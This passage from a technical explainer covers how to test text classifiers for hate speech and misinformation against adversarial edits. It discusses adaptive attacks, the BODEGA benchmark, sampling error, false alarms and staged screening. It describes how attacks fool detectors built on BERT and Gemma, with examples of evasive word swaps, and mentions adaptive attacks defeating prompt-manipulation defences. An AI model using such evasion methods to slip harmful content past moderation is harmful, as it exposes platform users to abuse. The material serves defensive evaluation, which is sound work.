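*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains a different problem, caused by edits that are too small. Suppose an editor changes "Get out, you idiot" to "Come in, you idiot" and labels the result harmless. "Idiot" now appears under both labels, so the detector may learn to ignore it, even though it is often a useful sign of abuse. A better set of pairs would change each relevant feature in turn and include quotations, negations and reclaimed terms.

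### Checking entailment in both directions

A defender who uses paraphrases can also discard those that change the meaning. A filter keeps a paraphrase only if a model classifies it and the original as entailing each other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must accept the other.

The filter should check entailment in both directions. "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here" entails "Nobody wants you here", so checking only that the original entails the paraphrase could let through a paraphrase that dropped the insult. A check that the paraphrase also entails the original would reject it. The filter should also reject "'Girls can't code' is nonsense" as a paraphrase of "Girls can't code".

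The filter depends on the accuracy of its entailment model, though, and MNLI tests how well a model judges entailment. In one example from Chen and colleagues, BERT correctly predicted that a sentence about employers still driving entails that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. When "employers" was changed to "employee" in the second sentence, BERT still predicted entailment with 99.5% confidence. A newer model may be more reliable, but defenders should test it on antonyms and negation before using it to choose training data.

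Entailment also depends on what a text claims, not how hostile it is, so a neutral legal sentence about returning to one's country and a hostile remark making the same claim could entail each other. Commands and insults are even harder to test for entailment, because they often make no clear claim.

### Writing down which differences count

Some disagreements about whether a text is harmful can't be settled by studying the text because they depend on which rules apply. All four of Wang and Song's models called "You are human garbage" hate speech, while HateCheck labels it non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group. A platform that bans all personal abuse would still want to flag it. A platform's policy therefore has to specify which groups it protects and how to treat quotations, reclaimed terms and attacks on individuals.

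Willats and colleagues built a system that looks up the relevant part of a written policy before judging each text. When they added Trump voters, furries (fans of human-like animal characters) and homeless people to the policy's list of protected groups, the system reached an F1 score of 0.972 on texts about them. When they removed one group from the list, it correctly allowed 97% to 99% of the texts about that group. But removing furries or homeless people also lowered its detection of attacks on Trump voters from 94% to about 85%, although the policy still protected Trump voters.

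Giving a model a definition of hate speech doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it evenly. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, to their prompt. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change that wasn't statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

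In Chance and Chang's tests on reclaimed slurs, definitions also had mixed effects, raising the F1 scores of four systems and lowering those of two. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose most, from 0.45 to 0.64, after its policy stated that reclaimed language isn't a violation. But the average violation score it gave fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, which increases the risk of missing real abuse.

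## Testing against unseen attacks and attackers who know the defence

A defence that works on the attacks its designers tested may fail on others. Researchers check for this by keeping some attacks out of training, but they often call an attack "unseen" even when the defence was trained on nearly the same edits, as happened with ToxicTrap.

### Leaving out whole families of edits

A stricter test leaves a whole family of attacks, meaning all those that make the same kind of edit, out of training. If the family is word swaps, training can't include any attack that swaps words, whether the replacements come from a thesaurus or a language model. The researchers train one detector for each left-out family and test every detector on every family. The table uses invented after-attack accuracies to show what the results might look like, with bold marking the family that the detector didn't train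 on.

| Left out of training | Misspellings | Look-alike letters | Word swaps | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | **69%** | 90% | 84% | 75% |
| Look-alike letters | 88% | **62%** | 85% | 74% |
| Word swaps | 89% | 91% | **66%** | 70% |
| Paraphrases | 88% | 90% | 83% | **51%** |

The 16 figures average 78%, but those for unseen families average 62%, and the lowest figure is 51%. Readers need the full table to see all three.

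Defences can also rank differently by mean score than by minimum score. In Tuck and Verma's transfer tests, a tamper detector called TextShield averaged an F1 score of 0.80 on new attacks, compared with 0.84 for their own detector, GPS. But TextShield's lowest score was 0.73, and GPS's was 0.65. They also changed the attacked classifier between training and testing. GPS's score fell from 0.89 to 0.83 when it had trained on attacks against RoBERTa and faced attacks against DeBERTa, a newer related model, but it improved slightly when the two classifiers were swapped.

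The left-out attack family shouldn't influence the detector's design either. Chai and colleagues didn't train LLM-SGA on any attack, but its prompt names the kinds of edit that their four attacks make. Coded vocabulary or split-up characters would be a better test of how LLM-SGA handles attacks it wasn't designed for.

### Why the tested worst case is too favourable

The minimum over a few tested attacks can overstate generalisability over all attacks but never understate it (see the first section). Testing ten attacks that swap words in similar ways does little to reduce the overstatement, because they are likely to fail on the same texts.

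Even with a fixed set of attacks, the usual worst case assumes that the attacker uses one method for everything. A real poster can try a misspelling first and then a paraphrase. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, therefore recommends taking the most successful attack for each text separately. If c(x, a) is 1 when the detector is right about text x under attack a, and 0 otherwise, the two measures are:

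worst single attack = minimum over a of [average over x of c(x, a)]

worst attack for each text = average over x of [minimum over a of c(x, a)]

Suppose one attack gets three of ten texts past a detector, and another attack gets three different texts past it. The detector resists each attack on 70% of the texts, but it resists both on only 40%. In the rumour experiment, the four attacks' success rates against LLM-SGA with BERT added up to 88%, and the highest was 32%. If all four attacks targeted the same tweets, someone who could try them all would succeed on between 32% and 88% of the tweets, depending on how much the attacks' successes overlapped.

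### Replayed texts, rerun attacks and adaptive attacks

Papers use three different tests to show that a defence works under attack, and a low success rate means something different in each.

| Test | What the attacker does | What a low success rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Submits texts that fooled an undefended detector | The defence undoes edits aimed at another system |
| Rerun | Runs a known attack again, with the defended system answering its queries | That search procedure does badly against the defence |
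| Adaptive attack | Studies the defence, then designs or changes an attack to defeat it | A serious attempt by someone who knew the defence failed |

Tuck and Verma used a replay test, in which all the adversarial texts had fooled the classifier but no attack had also tried to evade GPS. The LLM-SGA experiments appear to use replay too, judging by their description. Replay is still a reasonable model of people who copy a disguised post from elsewhere, and a defence that fails a replay test is unlikely to stop more capable attackers.

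Rerunning the attack gives it new feedback, but that feedback may not help. A majority vote, as in RanMASK, can hide the small score changes that guide the search, and random rephrasings can add noise to them.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends several ways to check whether an attack has failed for reasons like these. One is to relax the limits on the attacker and see whether the success rate rises. An attacker who doesn't have to keep the meaning can turn a threat into a remark about basketball, so the success rate should approach 100%, and if it doesn't, the search is broken. Another check is whether an attack designed for the defended system does at least as well as a replay, as it should.

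The guide assumes that attackers know how the defence works, but it lets the defender keep some information secret if that information is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out through queries. Rephrasings that a language model generates afresh for each post would qualify, but a fixed list of banned words wouldn't if people could discover it by posting.

### What happened to the image defences

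The main evidence for adaptive testing comes from images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them made standard attacks fail by disrupting the gradients they follow. New attacks designed to overcome this reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. The remaining two defences, both forms of adversarial training, performed as originally claimed, but their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%.

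Some of these defences closely resemble the ones for text. PixelDefend, which purifies an image before classifying it, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack, but a different attack reduced this to 9%. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. It kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, and they dismissed a search over many more random versions as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the randomness reduced the accuracy to zero. A tamper detector failed even a replay test once the adversarial images were far enough past the decision boundary, as several text detectors did in the ADDMU experiments.

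By 2020 nearly all new image defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 of them and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the earlier tests had reused an attack that defeated a previous defence, without adapting the attack to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried, and often needed to target only one or two components of a complicated defence. No single attack would have worked on all 13, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated.

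They argue that the original tests gave too little reason to believe in the underlying ideas, not that the ideas are worthless. The exact results are also weak evidence about text, where an attacker has to search through words rather than adjust pixels gradually. This makes attacks harder to design and a poor search easier to mistake for a strong defence. More recently, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models through their prompts.

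An adaptive test of LLM-SGA or ARHOCD would have to include the language model, all the detectors and the weights. People would also have to check that the texts that got past the detectors still carry the harmful message.

### BODEGA and larger language models

Detectors are hard to compare when every paper uses its own data and attacks. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a common test for misinformation detectors. It covers highly partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours, with about 400 texts to attack in each task. For rumours, all of these texts are about the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, and the training data covers only other events, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the event.

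BODEGA's attacker knows the general design of the detector and its training data, sees its numerical scores and can send unlimited queries. In one example, an attack tried 26 versions of a sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left". Replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed the verdict from propaganda, at 95%, to no propaganda, at 55%.

If an attack changes the verdict, its score for that text is

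BODEGA score = similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

Both similarities run from 0 to 1, and the score is 0 if the verdict stays the same. Including character similarity makes the score a poor measure of the threat from paraphrases. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.9 in meaning and 0.3 in characters scores 0.27, while a misspelling with similarities of 0.8 and 0.98 scores 0.78, even though the paraphrase may be much harder to defend against.

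Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four detectors. The table covers the cases where the detector had caught a non-credible text and the attacker had to make it pass as credible. It shows the average score of the most successful attack, and a higher score means the detector was easier to fool.

| Task | Small network trained from scratch | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
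| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Both Gemma models were easier to fool than BERT on three of the four tasks, although they usually classified unedited texts better. According to the paper's abstract, attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. That figure is the relative difference between 0.52 and 0.41 in fact checking, not a gap in success rates. The gaps for propaganda and rumours may be due to chance, since only about a third of the texts in those sets are non-credible. When any wrong verdict counted as a success, Gemma 7B was harder to fool than BERT on news and propaganda, and about equally hard on rumours. The results show that larger models aren't always more robust, but they are only weak evidence that size makes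 a model easier to fool.

Automatic similarity scores also let through some edits that change the correct answer. Przybyła and colleagues checked the 80 highest-scoring results of one attack on the small network by hand and found that 14 had changed the meaning too much. One edit changed the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an "American 1986 film" to "1987", which made the claim false, so the detector's new verdict was correct.

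Newer attacks do better on the same benchmark. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) succeeded on over 99% of texts against detectors that included BERT and an adversarially trained RoBERTa. They didn't test large current models. The Chinese-character experiments did include GPT-5.5, but they used fixed edits instead of searching for ones that would fool it, so they don't show how such models compare with BERT under an attack that does search. Detectors that look up evidence also have more parts to attack. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, lists retrieval, tools and memory among their possible weak points.

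### Sampling error

Suppose 16 of 80 attacked texts get past a detector, a success rate of 20%. If the texts are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 80) = 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 29%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 texts.

Researchers often repeat an experiment many times, but this removes only the variation between runs. Let q be the chance that a particular text fools the detector in one run. With n texts and R runs, the variance of the measured success rate is

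(variance of q between texts) / n + (average of q × (1 − q)) / (nR)

More runs shrink only the second term. The table shows the standard error for 80 texts in three cases, all with a true success rate of 20%.

| How the texts differ | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth always succeed and the rest never do | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Half succeed 40% of the time and the rest never do | 4.5 points | 2.4 points |
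| All succeed 20% of the time | 4.5 points | 1.0 point |

The last case is unlikely, because some texts are harder to disguise than others. For the hate-speech dataset ETHOS, Chai and colleagues set aside only 100 comments for testing, so a detector that classified 80% of them correctly would leave 80 to attack. If all 20 of their runs used the same comments, a statistically significant difference shows that the result would probably recur on those comments, but it is much weaker evidence about new ones. In the HateBench replication, a fresh sample of texts lowered success rates by several points.

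Testing two defences on the same texts reduces the uncertainty in comparing them, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose eight of the 80 texts fool only the first defence and four fool only the second. The first is then fooled five percentage points more often, but the standard error is 4.3 points, so the difference is still too uncertain to choose between them.

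Sampling error can also inflate the measured worst case. If four attacks each have a true success rate of 20%, and each is tested on 80 texts with independent sampling errors, the highest measured rate will average nearly 25%. A published worst case may therefore be too high for the tested attacks while still being too low for attacks in general.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Test collections contain a far higher share of harmful text than most platforms would. The three datasets that Chai and colleagues used are between 12% and 44% harmful. The next table shows how the share of flags that are correct changes with the share of posts that are harmful, for a detector that catches 85% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

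| Share of posts that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 44% | 87% |
| 12% | 54% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

If 1% of posts are harmful, the detector correctly flags 85 out of 10,000 posts and wrongly flags 990, much as in the earlier example of a tamper detector. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

A defence that runs on every post can wrongly flag many more harmless posts, even if it stops many attacks. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them are harmful, and 1,000 of those are disguised. If a defence raises the share of disguised posts caught from 40% to 80%, it catches 400 more. If it also raises the false-positive rate by one percentage point, it wrongly flags 9,900 more harmless posts, or about 25 for every extra catch. An experiment that tests only attacked texts would miss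 these false positives, so testers should also measure performance on a large sample of ordinary posts. For a tamper detector, they should also show how detections and false alarms change with the threshold.

### What a vote costs

With M detectors and N rephrasings, LLM-SGA needs one language model response and M(N + 1) detector runs for each post. The language model accounts for most of the computation. A model's computation is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it processes. For a 30-token post, writing five rephrasings with an eight-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 150 = 1,200 units. Thirty runs of detectors with about 0.1 billion parameters each take 30 × 30 × 0.1 = 90 units.

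Dropping four of the five detectors would therefore save only about 6% of the work, and it would remove the ensemble, which was the most valuable part of ARHOCD. Using two rephrasings instead of five would save about 60%. By the same estimate, running one detector on 1,000 masked copies and taking a vote requires 3,000 units, more than twice as much as LLM-SGA. Chai and colleagues report that their system is efficient enough for practical use, but whether it is depends on the number of posts and how quickly the platform needs an answer.

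Some methods can use much less computation with little loss in performance. GPS, for example, kept over 98% of its performance when Tuck and Verma masked five words per text instead of 50.

### Screening in stages and human review

A platform can save most of the cost by running a cheap detector on every post and the expensive system only on posts that the first one finds suspicious. Suppose the cheap detector catches 95% of harmful posts and flags 20% of harmless ones. The second system then catches 90% of the harmful posts it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. For 10,000 posts with 1% harmful, the results are:

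| | Harmful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100 | 9,900 |
| After the first stage | 95 | 1,980 |
| After the second stage | about 86 | 99 |

The system that needs more compute runs on only 21% of the posts, and 46% of the final flags are correct, compared with 8% for the single detector, which catches about the same number of harmful posts. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two stages would tend to make mistakes on the same posts.

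However, attackers only need to get past the first stage. If 60% of disguised posts do so, the whole system can't catch more than 40% of them, no matter how good the second stage is. The first stage therefore needs some protection too, such as Unicode folding and spelling repair, which take very little compute. An adaptive test also has to attack both stages together, because a strong result for the second stage alone doesn't account for posts that never reach it.

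Przybyła and colleagues note that platforms use classifiers both to make automatic decisions and to filter posts before people review them. At a million posts a day, the single detector would send reviewers about 107,500 posts, and the two-stage system about 18,500. If one reviewer can judge 500 posts a day, the platform would need about 215 reviewers with the single detector and 37 with the two-stage system.

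Reviewers should also read a random sample of posts that no detector flagged, because an attack that gets past every stage won't appear among the flagged posts. In the two-stage example, about one unflagged post in 680 is harmful, so reviewers would have to read around 6,800 to find ten. Checking posts that users have reported would turn up more harmful posts, but it would miss disguised ones that circulate only among people who agree with them.
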